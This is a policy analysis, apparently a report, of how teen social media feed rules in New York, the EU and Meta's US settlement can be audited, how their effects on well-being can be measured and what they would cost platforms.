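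Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) cites a system that took 73.9 seconds on one A100, a data-centre chip, to run a model with 125 million parameters once and prove the result. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that an existing prover stopped getting faster beyond 16 processor threads, and that memory use grows with the size of the calculation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and concluded that the method needs more research before companies can use it on the largest models.

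Instagram scores about 500 posts each time someone opens the main feed. If each score took 73.9 seconds to prove, proving one feed would take about ten hours on one chip, so proving every feed is infeasible. Proving a random sample of 300 feeds would take about 128 days on one chip, or one day on 128 chips. These estimates are rough, and the true figures could be very different because the ranking models may be larger or smaller than the one in the example. The company would also have to publish its fingerprints before learning which sessions the inspector had chosen.

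In 2023, Daniel Kang, one of ZKAUDIT's designers, produced a proof for Twitter's ranking algorithm that kept its weights secret (Fortune, 2023). Such a proof shows that the declared model ran on the declared inputs, but not that the inputs were genuine, that the child's phone displayed the result, or that the model obeys the law. An inspector would still have to compare the proven feeds with recorded screens and read the list of inputs. The proof adds little for a chronological feed, because the inspector can check the order by sorting the posts.

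## Who does the checking

The most revealing tests need a platform's logs, ranking weights and experiment records, and few people outside the company can demand them. New York, the European Union and the states that settled with Meta have given that power to different bodies.

| Who checks | Evidence they can get | What they can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's attorney general | Company records, by subpoena | Sue for a court order and penalties |
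| Auditor in Meta's settlement | Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents | Report to the states and require a corrective plan |
| Auditors that platforms hire under EU law | Company data and staff | Publish an opinion on compliance |
| European Commission | Records, explanations of algorithms, inspections | Order changes and fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Approved researchers in the EU | Platform data relevant to risks in the EU | Publish findings |
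| Users and campaign groups | What the app shows on screen | Complain, or in some EU countries sue |

### New York: records on demand

The SAFE for Kids Act leaves enforcement to the attorney general, whose office must run a website where the public can report platforms. The office can also start its own investigations, subpoena documents and ask a court to stop a violation, take back the company's gains from it and impose penalties. The act gives parents no right to sue.

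How much investigators can prove will depend on the records the company has kept. The detailed record-keeping duties in New York's rules concern age checks. Outside testers must certify those checks every year, but no outsider has to certify the feeds. If a platform deletes its ranking logs after a month, investigators who arrive in July may find no record of what a child saw in April.

The possible penalties give companies a reason to be careful anyway. If a platform wrongly gave 100,000 children a personalised feed and a court counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. At ten violations per child, it would be $5 billion.

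### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will review how the company carries out the required changes, without waiting for a complaint, and Meta will pay the reasonable costs. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers regard the auditor as a key but imperfect part of the deal, and that New Mexico did not get an auditor in its own court order.

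Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together. If they can't agree, the choice goes to dispute resolution. Because Meta has to approve the auditor, Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack are only half right when they say, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, that this is the first time someone other than Meta will choose who examines its product design.

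The deadline for appointing the auditor was 26 October 2026, according to PPC Land. By early December neither Meta nor the states appeared to have publicly named one. Within 90 days of the appointment, the auditor, the committee and Meta must agree a work plan that sets the methods, measures and costs. If they cannot agree, the auditor sets a reasonable plan alone. If the auditor was appointed on the last permitted day, the plan would be due by 24 January 2027, the day before New York's rules take effect.

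The auditor can see Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question its staff, as long as the material is reasonably relevant to the settlement's requirements. Meta may withhold legally privileged material but must describe what it withheld and why. This access is enough for the auditor to rerun the ranking software on logged sessions and read Meta's experiment records.

**Reports.** Each reporting cycle covers four quarters and then follows a fixed timetable:

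1. The auditor sends Meta a draft within 30 days of the end of the period.
2. Meta has 30 days to comment.
3. The final report follows 30 days later. It must state whether the auditor found material gaps or weaknesses, on what evidence, and whether Meta has fixed them.
4. Meta must write a corrective plan within 30 days. Within 90 days it must have the auditor's approval and have started work.

A fault that appeared on the first day of a reporting period could therefore last about 18 months before Meta had to start correcting it. The auditor can take concerns straight to the states' committee, so a serious fault should be dealt with sooner.

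Only material weaknesses trigger a corrective plan. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding". If the auditor found that the non-personalised feed was showing strangers' posts to one teenager in ten, Meta would almost certainly have to fix it. But Meta could refuse to reword the prompt if the auditor merely thought that doing so would lead more teenagers to choose the feed.

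**Publication.** The auditor must publish an executive summary of each final report, listing any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them, but omitting non-public and proprietary information. The full reports go to the states, which apparently have to keep them confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform-safety non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is therefore unlikely to see the data, and that parents won't be able to judge for themselves how safe the apps are.

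The first summary is more than a year away. If the first reporting period began in late October 2026, when the auditor's term was due to start, the final report would arrive around the end of January 2028. New York's and California's rules would have been in force for a year by then.

The auditor's term ends 120 days after the fifth final report, which on the same assumption would be in May 2032. The first phase of the time limits also ends in about early 2032. Most of the other terms, apparently including the non-personalised feed, last until August 2036. Meta would therefore have to offer the feed for about four more years with no auditor checking it.

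The states could still go to court. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the courts that enter the judgments keep the power to enforce or change them, but private parties gain no right to enforce the settlement. A teenager whose feed option doesn't work can complain but must rely on an attorney general to act.

### The feed option arrives

The non-personalised feed is the first of Meta's promises that outsiders can check. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) reports that it was available to US teenagers by 4 December. Teenagers who choose it can still visit the recommended feed.

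Reports differ on whether a teenager's choice of the chronological feed lasts. Hutchinson describes an opt-out that teenagers can use themselves. Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a ‘Following’ feed* reports that "Following" becomes the default only for teenagers whose supervising parent has selected it. If so, a teenager without a supervising parent could open the chronological feed but would see the recommended one again on the next visit.

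The settlement requires more than that. By late December, Meta must give teenagers themselves an accessible way to make the non-personalised feed their default home feed. Ammon News may have misdescribed the feature, or Meta may have released it in stages. Anyone with a teenager's phone can check in a minute whether the app keeps the feed as the default, by choosing it, closing the app and opening it again.

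### A Dutch case about a choice that didn't last

Meta has already lost a court case over this kind of breach. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, as Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires, but the apps went back to the personalised feed when the user closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, brought the case in Amsterdam.

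On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. It found that a choice that keeps resetting undermines the user's freedom to choose, which the act is meant to protect. The judge ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's selection when the app restarts. Meta had two weeks to comply in the Netherlands, or it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The case was urgent because a national election was due at the end of the month.

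The ruling was provisional because it came in fast-track proceedings. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission should handle such questions because rulings by national courts would split the EU's single market. The argument has some merit, since courts in the 27 member states could set different standards for the same button. But the Commission began investigating Meta's protection of minors in May 2024 and did not issue its preliminary findings on addictive design until July 2026.

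Bits of Freedom needed none of Meta's data, because every user could see the breach. A campaign group would find it much harder to prove that a company was secretly using watch time. The €5 million penalty was also small, since it was less than Meta earned from advertising in an average fifteen minutes in the second quarter of 2026, when its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion. A ruling against it may still matter more to Meta than the money, because other groups can copy the case.

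American campaign groups mostly cannot sue over a feed that resets itself, because neither New York's act nor the settlement allows them to.

### Europe's auditors, researchers and fines

More people can see the evidence under EU law than under New York's. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each of the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving it.

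European readers therefore get the report itself, while Americans will get a summary of Meta's. But an EU platform picks its own auditor without a regulator's agreement. The act requires auditors to be independent and forbids fees that depend on the result, but a firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The published reports can also be vague, as YouTube's was about its age checks.

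Article 40 goes further and gives regulators and researchers access to platforms' data. Regulators can demand any data they need to check compliance and require a platform to explain how its recommender system works. Researchers can apply for non-public data if they are independent of commercial interests, belong to a research organisation and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to minors and to mental well-being. A national regulator vets the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create a serious security risk or expose trade secrets. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

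A team could use this to request records of what minors' feeds contained before and after a design change. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025. Platforms have resisted an older duty to let researchers use data that is already public, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

Only the Commission can impose the largest penalties on platforms of this size. Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $237 billion a year in mid-2026, so a 6% fine would be roughly $14 billion. New York would need nearly three million violations to match that. But the Commission is slow and has to show that a platform did too little about a risk, while New York's attorney general has to show only that a child got a forbidden feed.

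The New York and EU systems would work well together, because New York has a rule whose breaches are simple to prove but no routine way of looking for them, while the EU has auditors and researchers examining platforms whose duties are less clearly defined. Meta's users in New York come closest to having both, because New York also joined the settlement. But the settlement's auditor reviews Meta's promises to the states, not its compliance with New York's act, and TikTok and YouTube have no such auditor.

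### Can anyone outside measure the results?

A platform can follow every rule and still leave children no better off, and critics of the settlement say outsiders won't be able to tell if that happens. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, told Bansal and Hendrix that harm "must be independently measured". He also said the deal "allows Meta to define harm", according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026).

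Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, was harsher, telling Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the deal was a "Trojan horse" for industry self-regulation, with no real disclosure of harm and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data. He had had only an hour to look at the document, and he seems to have been wrong about internal data, which the auditor can inspect. His complaint about disclosure is stronger, because the public will see only the summaries.

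The settlement's defenders reply that the auditor will check results as well as compliance. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the monitoring would ensure the protections "are actually effective". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will regularly assess "both the implementation and the efficacy" of the new features.

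The terms support a narrower claim. The auditor mainly reviews implementation, and Meta must supply performance data for a few specific measures. For the pauses after 60 and 90 minutes, it must give separate figures for teenagers who average at least an hour a day and those who average at least 90 minutes. It must also report how well its software finds several accounts belonging to one teenager. PPC Land's detailed account of the terms mentions no such requirement for the non-personalised feed. The work plan sets the auditor's measures, so it could add one, and this is probably the states' best opportunity to find out what the feed does.

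One clause bans Meta from making misleading statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. The independent audit does not cover that clause, and the states can enforce it only if a majority of their committee agrees and they give Meta 30 days' notice. If Meta announced next year that teenagers disliked the new feed and were no happier on it, the auditor might have the data to check the claim but would have no duty to do so.

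IAPP reports that Meta has also promised an independent research foundation and would share data with it from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the settlement or the judgment, so the states can't enforce the promise through either document.

EFF points out that more measurement has drawbacks. The settlement requires Meta to collect and keep more information about teenagers, and nothing in it stops attorneys general from seeking that information for their own law enforcement. EFF also fears that a state could use its enforcement powers to press Meta into hiding posts about abortion or sexuality from teenagers. That risk comes mainly from the settlement's content terms. Checking that a feed is chronological doesn't require judging any post, unless a state starts to dispute which posts Meta may remove as unsafe.

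Article 40 comes closest to meeting the critics' objections, because it lets people the company didn't choose study its data and publish what they find. But it covers risks in the EU, and Meta's settlement applies only in the participating American states and territories. European researchers could use it to study EU teenagers who choose a feed without profiling. It gives nobody a right to the records of the American teenagers who are about to get the new feed and the two-hour limit.

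## How to measure effects on well-being and attention

An auditor who confirms that Instagram shows a fourteen-year-old her friends' posts in time order has established compliance, but not whether she sleeps better, feels happier or concentrates for longer. Children's mood could also improve for an unrelated reason in a year when platforms ignored the law.

Evaluators should also measure whether the rule changed how children use their phones. Three months after Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s began, eSafety found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or well-being. But 81.5% of the children were still using the restricted apps, so the finding is almost no evidence about whether leaving the apps would have helped.

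### What to measure

Time spent is the simplest outcome, and platforms record it exactly. One platform's log can't show whether a child has moved to another app, but tracking software on the child's phone can, if families accept it. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), which describes the methods of the Australian study, 3,036 children were eligible for phone tracking. Of these, 940 agreed and had their parents' consent, 318 installed the software and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. To protect privacy, the software doesn't record which websites children visit, so it misses social media opened in a browser.

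Kleinberg and colleagues used a model to show that even a perfect record of time and sessions can't separate wanted use from unwanted use. Researchers can try to measure regretted use by asking users afterwards whether the time was worth it. This comes closest to what the laws mean by "addictive", but the answer depends on when researchers ask. In Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the British government, a 15-year-old said that scrolling was enjoyable at the time but felt like a waste afterwards. A pop-up during that session and a question at bedtime would have produced opposite results. Regular questions may also make children more aware of their habits and so change those habits.

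Depression and mood scales add up answers to standard questions, often about the previous week or two. Researchers have used them for decades, so results are easy to compare. But many healthy children already report few symptoms, so their scores have little room to improve, and an argument with a friend can change a score more than any feed. Children may also give the answer they think the researchers want, and eSafety warns that some may answer falsely to protest against the ban. Parents' answers can differ from their children's. After three months, Australian parents thought their children were less bothered when they couldn't go online, but the children's own answers had not changed.

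Sleep should respond faster than depression, because a child who stops scrolling at midnight can fall asleep sooner that night. Children's expectations can bias their reports of sleep as well as mood. Wristbands avoid that problem, but they can mistake lying still for sleeping, and some children take them off. A University of Birmingham team plans to use wearable devices to study the UK's ban on social media for under-16s, due by spring 2027. The team is one of ten funded by Wellcome, a health research charity. Sebastian, Wellcome's head of evidence for mental health, describes the projects in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health*.

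School results don't depend on how a child feels about the law, but Australian pupils sit national literacy and numeracy tests just once every two years, in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Only 443 of the 3,036 eligible children in the Australian study completed the permissions that let researchers use these scores.

Attention is the hardest outcome to measure. In a typical test, a child watches digits flash on a screen for several minutes and presses a key for every digit except one. Mistakes and uneven reaction times indicate lapses in attention. The scoring is objective, but children improve with practice, so the study needs a comparison group that takes the test equally often. A child who concentrates for a five-minute test beside a researcher may still be unable to finish a chapter at home.

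Device logs record everyday phone use, such as how often a child unlocks the phone or how long one app stays open before the child switches to another. But a feed rule affects phone use directly, so the logs can change even if attention doesn't. If a duller feed leads a girl to close TikTok after two minutes instead of forty, her log will show more switching, which an analyst could mistake for worse attention. If she moves to a laptop, her phone log will show less switching, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that her concentration has improved.

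A study that measures all of these outcomes will probably find a change in at least one of them by luck. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At the 1% level that eSafety uses, it would be 18%. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by publicly naming one main outcome before they collect any data.

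### How many people a study needs

Two randomly chosen groups of teenagers will differ slightly in average mood even if nobody changes their feeds. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n) SD. A study that tests at the 5% level treats a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. For an effect of *d* SD, this gives:

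**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group. Such an effect would move the average child from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which matters little to one child but could matter across millions.

If only some people in the treated group use the new feed, the average effect on the whole group shrinks in proportion. For example, if one in five uses an optional feed that helps its users by 0.05 SD, the group's average rises by 0.01 SD. Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people.

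| Effect on a child whose feed changes | People per group if everyone's feed changes | People per group if one in five takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 9,800 |
| 0.09 SD | 1,900 | 48,500 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 157,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 436,000 |

The second row matches the gain among adults whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut their social media use. The last row is the earlier rough guess for a teenager whose use falls by 20 minutes a day.

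People who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't, as the X experiment showed. Comparing only the fifth who took up the feed with everyone else would save money, but any difference in well-being or attention might not be due to the feed. eSafety plans to compare children who follow Australia's restrictions with children who don't, and accepts that this can't rule out other explanations.

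A better way to save money is to measure the same children before and after the change. If their earlier and later scores correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts the required sample by 36%, from 6,300 to about 4,000 per group. This works only if children stay in the study. eSafety started with 4,121 parent-child pairs and expects to lose about half of the remaining participants at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 pairs by the final one.

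### Designs open to a regulator

A regulator can measure effects on children's sleep and mood through surveys, without any platform's help, provided there is a suitable group to compare the children with. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu told Scimex in August that nobody outside Meta can measure whether the company's settlement works. He is right about measurements that depend on Meta's internal records, which few outsiders can demand.

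The strongest design is a randomised rollout, in which the rule would require each platform to give the new feed to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users first and to the rest six months later. Any difference between the two groups during those six months would be due to the feed or to chance. New York has given up this opportunity because its rules will cover every minor on the same day. Australia could still make a similar comparison, because platforms there must ask users over 16 to choose a default feed, and the government could let them ask a random half first.

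A prompt like this changes only some people's feeds, so researchers divide the difference in average outcome between the groups by the difference in the share who switched. Suppose 25% of prompted users have switched feeds, against 5% of those still waiting, and the prompted group's average well-being is 0.01 SD higher. The estimated gain for users who switched because of the prompt is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 SD. This estimate is valid only if the prompt affects well-being solely by changing the feed. Dividing doesn't reduce the required sample, which is still 157,000 people per group.

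**Different start dates.** If the rollout wasn't randomised, researchers can compare states whose feed rules took effect at different times. Suppose average depression scores fall from 10.0 to 9.6 in New York after January, and from 10.4 to 10.2 in a state without a feed rule. The estimated effect is (9.6 − 10.0) − (10.2 − 10.4) = −0.2 points. Subtracting the second state's change removes the effect of anything that changed scores equally in both states, such as the school calendar.

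The method assumes that without the rule, scores in the two states would have moved in parallel. With only one state on each side, a new school phone policy in either could produce the whole difference, so researchers need several states. California would be a poor comparison for New York because California's rules also change on 1 January. Meta's two-hour limit is due by late February in almost every state, including New York. The comparison subtracts the limit's average effect, but limiting the heaviest users leaves less for the feed rule to improve. An estimate from spring 2027 would therefore measure the rule's effect on top of a time limit.

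New York also has little time to collect baseline data. Sebastian makes the same point about the UK, where teams are trying to measure young people's mental health before the ban begins.

Researchers could compare New Yorkers a few months short of 18 with others who have just turned 18, since the two groups are alike in most ways except the rule that applies to them. New York lets a certified age check pass up to 15% of 17-year-olds as adults, and if that many already had an adult's feed, the study would need about 38% more people to detect the same effect. Some 17-year-olds will also have a parent's consent to that feed, which would further reduce the difference between the groups. Many teenagers leave school or home at about 18, which could affect their well-being and attention whatever feed they see.

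A University College London team plans to compare people just under and just over 16, the ban's age limit, within a survey of about 12,000 people aged 11 to 18. If their ages are evenly spread, about 375 people on each side will be within three months of the limit, enough to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The team can include a wider range of ages, but then it has to separate the ban's effect from the ordinary effects of growing up. The older group may also face restrictions, because the government has announced a voluntary six-hour curfew from midnight for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026).

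Researchers can also change the feed themselves with a browser extension that reorders posts before a volunteer sees them. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign without the company's help. An extension can change the ranking and leave the rest of the site alone, so it is a good way to test whether ranking itself does harm. But extensions work in web browsers, and teenagers mostly use phone apps. Recruiting thousands of minors, each with a parent's permission, would also be slow.

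### Why trials on individuals can mislead

Unlike the feed experiments described earlier, a law changes the feeds of a child's friends too. The best evidence on the difference this makes comes from a moment when a whole country was about to lose an app. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in early January 2025. The US government was due to ban TikTok on 19 January, and participants on average thought there was a 46% chance that it would. (TikTok went offline for about 14 hours before President Trump postponed the ban.)

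The researchers assigned each participant Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat and asked how much money they would require to give up that app for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stayed available, they alone gave up TikTok, or everyone lost TikTok. One in ten participants had a chance of receiving a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. If people demand more money to give up Instagram when TikTok is gone, Instagram is a substitute for TikTok.

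The table shows the share of participants who valued the other app more without TikTok, minus the share who valued it less, in percentage points.

| Other app | Participant alone loses TikTok | Everyone loses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | +13.9 | +48.1 |
| YouTube | +24.4 | +41.8 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | +14.8 |

The Snapchat row shows how badly an individual trial can mislead. Someone who gives up TikTok on their own has no more reason to open Snapchat, because it is mainly for messaging and their friends are no more active there. When everyone loses TikTok, friends move to Snapchat and it becomes more useful. In a follow-up survey of 601 users, the most important reason for switching to Snapchat was that friends were moving there, while for YouTube it was that users expected TikTok's video makers to move there.

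These valuations don't measure time use. For evidence on that, the researchers used a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates limited Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day each for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, students spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier trials on individuals, people moved only 9% to 41% of the time they cut to other apps. The challenge had no randomised control group, so other changes during those two weeks may explain part of the difference between these results. Bursztyn, one of the researchers, runs NOMO, a company that supplied data for the study.

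An individual trial is likely to understate how many children will move to apps a feed law doesn't cover, such as games and messaging, because under a law they will move together. It is also likely to exaggerate isolation. Teenagers in the British study said they felt cut off when their friends had no restrictions, and Savanta cautions that a rule for everyone might not have that effect. Both errors should be smaller for a feed rule than for a ban, since friends and their posts stay on the app.

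Researchers can capture these group effects by randomising whole schools or year groups. This requires more pupils than randomising individuals, because pupils in the same year share teachers, friends and exams, so each extra pupil adds less information. The required sample is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. With 150 pupils in a year group and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 2.5. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 15,600 pupils, or 104 year groups, in each arm of the trial. If the whole group's participation doubled the benefit to 0.1 SD, about 3,900 pupils in each arm would be enough.

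### What the first evaluations found

Australia's evaluation is the largest so far of a national restriction on children's social media, and its first results are mostly about failed enforcement. The three-month survey covered 803 children aged 10 to 15. A change in mood would have to be about 0.11 SD for eSafety to be likely to detect it at the 1% level, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between the children's scores before and after. Account holding fell by only ten percentage points. If every child who lost an account had gained 0.09 SD, the average across all the children would have risen by less than 0.01 SD, far too little for the survey to detect.

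Children expected a bigger change than they experienced. Before the ban, 43.8% thought it would affect them badly and 19.3% thought it would help. Three months later, 19.9% reported a negative effect, 11.5% a positive one and 65.4% none. They were using messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. They also reported doing more homework, which eSafety attributes partly to timing, since the first survey ran into the start of the summer holidays and the second took place during term. A New York study that compared December with April would have a similar problem.

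Social norms changed more than behaviour. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A trial of individual children can't produce this kind of collective effect, although eSafety notes that news coverage of the ban may explain these changes.

A separate University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents allows a rough comparison of those above and below the age limit. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). This pattern is consistent with the ban having a small effect, but use may rise at 16 even without a ban.

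eSafety has planned further surveys until late 2027 and a final report for early 2028. Because the ban covers the whole country and has no comparison group, eSafety expects to show whether the law contributed to any changes, and says it is less able to prove that the law caused them. Some of the intended benefits could take five to ten years to appear.

The British pilot, which Savanta ran in May 2026, was smaller and had a different purpose. Researchers interviewed 309 people aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month in one of four groups:

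- **15 minutes a day on each app.** Young people used the apps more deliberately and put messaging ahead of scrolling. This group broke the rules most often, and many moved to YouTube, television or games.
- **No social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m.** Families found this the easiest to enforce, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. Many teenagers shifted their use to earlier in the evening or to the next morning.
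- **Removing the apps.** Participants reported the clearest gains in concentration and family time, but also the most isolation, and many thought the approach too extreme to last.
- **No change**, as a control group.

When minutes were scarce, teenagers in the first group gave up scrolling in favor of messaging. This is relevant to feed laws because it suggests that they valued the feed less than contact with friends.

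The pilot can't support the government's claims, reported in MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026), that teenagers sleep better, feel less stressed and concentrate more when they are off social media, and that these results support its ban. Savanta wrote that it had not designed the study to establish causes. Families' preferences influenced which group they joined, and some switched afterwards. The evidence on sleep and concentration was what participants said in interviews. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. Even if the interview reports are accurate, the best ones on sleep came from the curfew, which is much milder than a ban.

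The Bradford trial described earlier should provide much better evidence, because year groups are randomly assigned to cut down on social media. The research programme running it, Born in Bradford, expected to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026, while pupils in the comparison group could still use social media freely. The trial will measure anxiety, sleep, bullying and time spent offline with friends and family. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children’s mental health* described plans for around 4,000 pupils in 30 schools, with WhatsApp and other messaging services still available.

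With 2,000 pupils in each group, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 SD, before allowing for the similarity of pupils in the same year group. The trial's registration lists only 10 to 12 schools. With a third of the pupils, the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 0.15 SD, though adjusting for baseline scores would lower it somewhat. Finding no effect on anxiety would not rule out a benefit of the size seen in adults.

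Some of the Wellcome projects are far larger. One University of Oxford team will use data from up to 40,000 pupils, and Cardiff University will use a survey of over 100,000 young people in Wales. Another Oxford team will compare British trends with those in countries without similar restrictions, a comparison that Australia's evaluation lacks. Wellcome has asked the teams to follow young people for at least a year. Like the Bradford trial, these projects study the effects of losing social media accounts or time on social media, not the effects of a change in ranking.

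## What it would cost

Platforms would lose advertising revenue under a feed rule, because a teenager who closes an app sooner sees fewer advertisements. They would also have to pay for new software, age checks and audits. Teenagers would miss some videos and people that only a ranked feed would have shown them, and some creators and advertisers would lose part of their audience. Most published estimates are of the platforms' costs, and they vary widely.

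### What platforms earn from minors

No large platform publishes its revenue by age. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) made the first outside estimate in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*. They took forecasts of each platform's 2022 US advertising revenue and used a simulation to divide it among age groups by minutes of use, based on surveys of how many people of each age used the platform and for how long. Across Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube, under-18s brought in an estimated total of nearly $11 billion, including more than $2 billion from children aged 12 or younger. Instagram earned the most, with $4.0 billion from 13- to 17-year-olds and $0.8 billion from younger children.

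In May 2026 Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that under-18s account for less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and that Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s would therefore have a "negligible" effect on its income (Meta, 2026). It reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025 (Meta, 2026), so 1% is about $2 billion. The Harvard estimate, which covers only Instagram in the United States three years earlier, is more than twice that.

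The estimates probably differ mainly because they measure age differently. In answers to US senators, Meta (2024) wrote that under-18s held about 6% of Instagram's US daily active accounts by self-reported age. It also gave a figure of 1% for Facebook, but did not tell the committee how it had established those users' ages. Raffoul and colleagues attributed 16% of Instagram's US revenue to under-18s, because their surveys asked about children's use and not about the birthdates on their accounts. Their figures therefore include a thirteen-year-old who signed up as a twenty-year-old, whom Meta's self-reported figure would count as an adult. Cutting the under-18 share from 16% to 6% would reduce their estimate of Instagram's US revenue from under-18s from $4.8 billion to $1.8 billion.

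Ad prices could explain much of the rest. Raffoul and colleagues had no data on revenue by age, so they assumed that a minute of use earns the same from a child as from an adult. Advertisers probably pay less to reach teenagers, who have less to spend than adults. If a minute of a teenager's use earned half as much, the $1.8 billion would fall to $0.9 billion, low enough for Meta's 1% to include some revenue from teenagers in other countries.

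So both figures could be roughly right. Only minors whom a platform has identified would lose their ranked feed, so the early loss would be closer to what Meta's figure implies. As age checks find more teenagers posing as adults, the loss would move towards the Harvard figure.

Young users are also worth more than their current revenue to a company that hopes to keep them for decades. At a trial in February 2026, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta presented a 2018 internal document containing the argument that, to win teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens", according to OPB's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026).

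A newer official estimate is much higher, but it is hard to believe. California's Department of Justice commissioned Evergreen Economics' *Economic Impact Analysis of Proposed Regulations* (2026) to assess its rules under SB 976. The consultancy calculated that the six platforms earn $1,467 a year from each of 5.9 million Californian minors, or $8.7 billion. California has 11.6% of the US population, so the same rate nationwide would produce $75 billion, about seven times the Harvard estimate and more than a third of Meta's worldwide revenue. Some of the consultancy's ratios are still useful because they do not depend on that total.

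### Working out the loss

A rough estimate of the platforms' yearly loss needs four inputs:

**loss = R × s × f − R × s × (1 − f) × a**

- *R* is the revenue from minors.
- *s* is the share of it that platforms earn on ranked feeds.
- *f* is the fall in the time minors spend there.
- *a* is the change in advertising revenue for each hour that remains. It is positive if the platform shows more advertisements and negative if each one earns less.

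The first part of the formula is the revenue the platform loses when users spend less time on it, and the second is the revenue it recovers from the time they still spend.

*R* is the Harvard estimate of $11 billion. Evergreen Economics assumes that minors spend 80% of their time on ranked feeds and that advertisements there earn 20% more than elsewhere, which makes *s* 83%. The values for *f* come from the 2020 experiment on adults, in which time spent fell 11% on Instagram and 21% on Facebook. Instagram's head has spoken of falls of up to 50%, but in engagement rather than time, so that figure is only a high case here. If an unranked hour earns the lower advertising rate, *a* is −17%. The table also shows a case in which platforms earn 10% more per hour by adding advertisements.

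| Fall in time | 10% more revenue per hour | Same revenue per hour | 17% less revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 21% | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 50% | $4.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $5.3 billion |

These figures are yearly losses for all six platforms if every US state removed ranking for every minor. In California alone, at the same revenue per hour, an 11% to 21% fall in hours of use would cost the platforms roughly $120 million to $220 million a year.

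Platforms could fairly easily recover the revenue lost from a small fall in time spent. A 12% increase in revenue per hour would make up for an 11% fall in time, and Facebook earned more from people scrolling when it switched off ranking in 2018. A 50% fall would require twice the revenue per hour, and showing enough advertisements to earn that would probably drive teenagers away.

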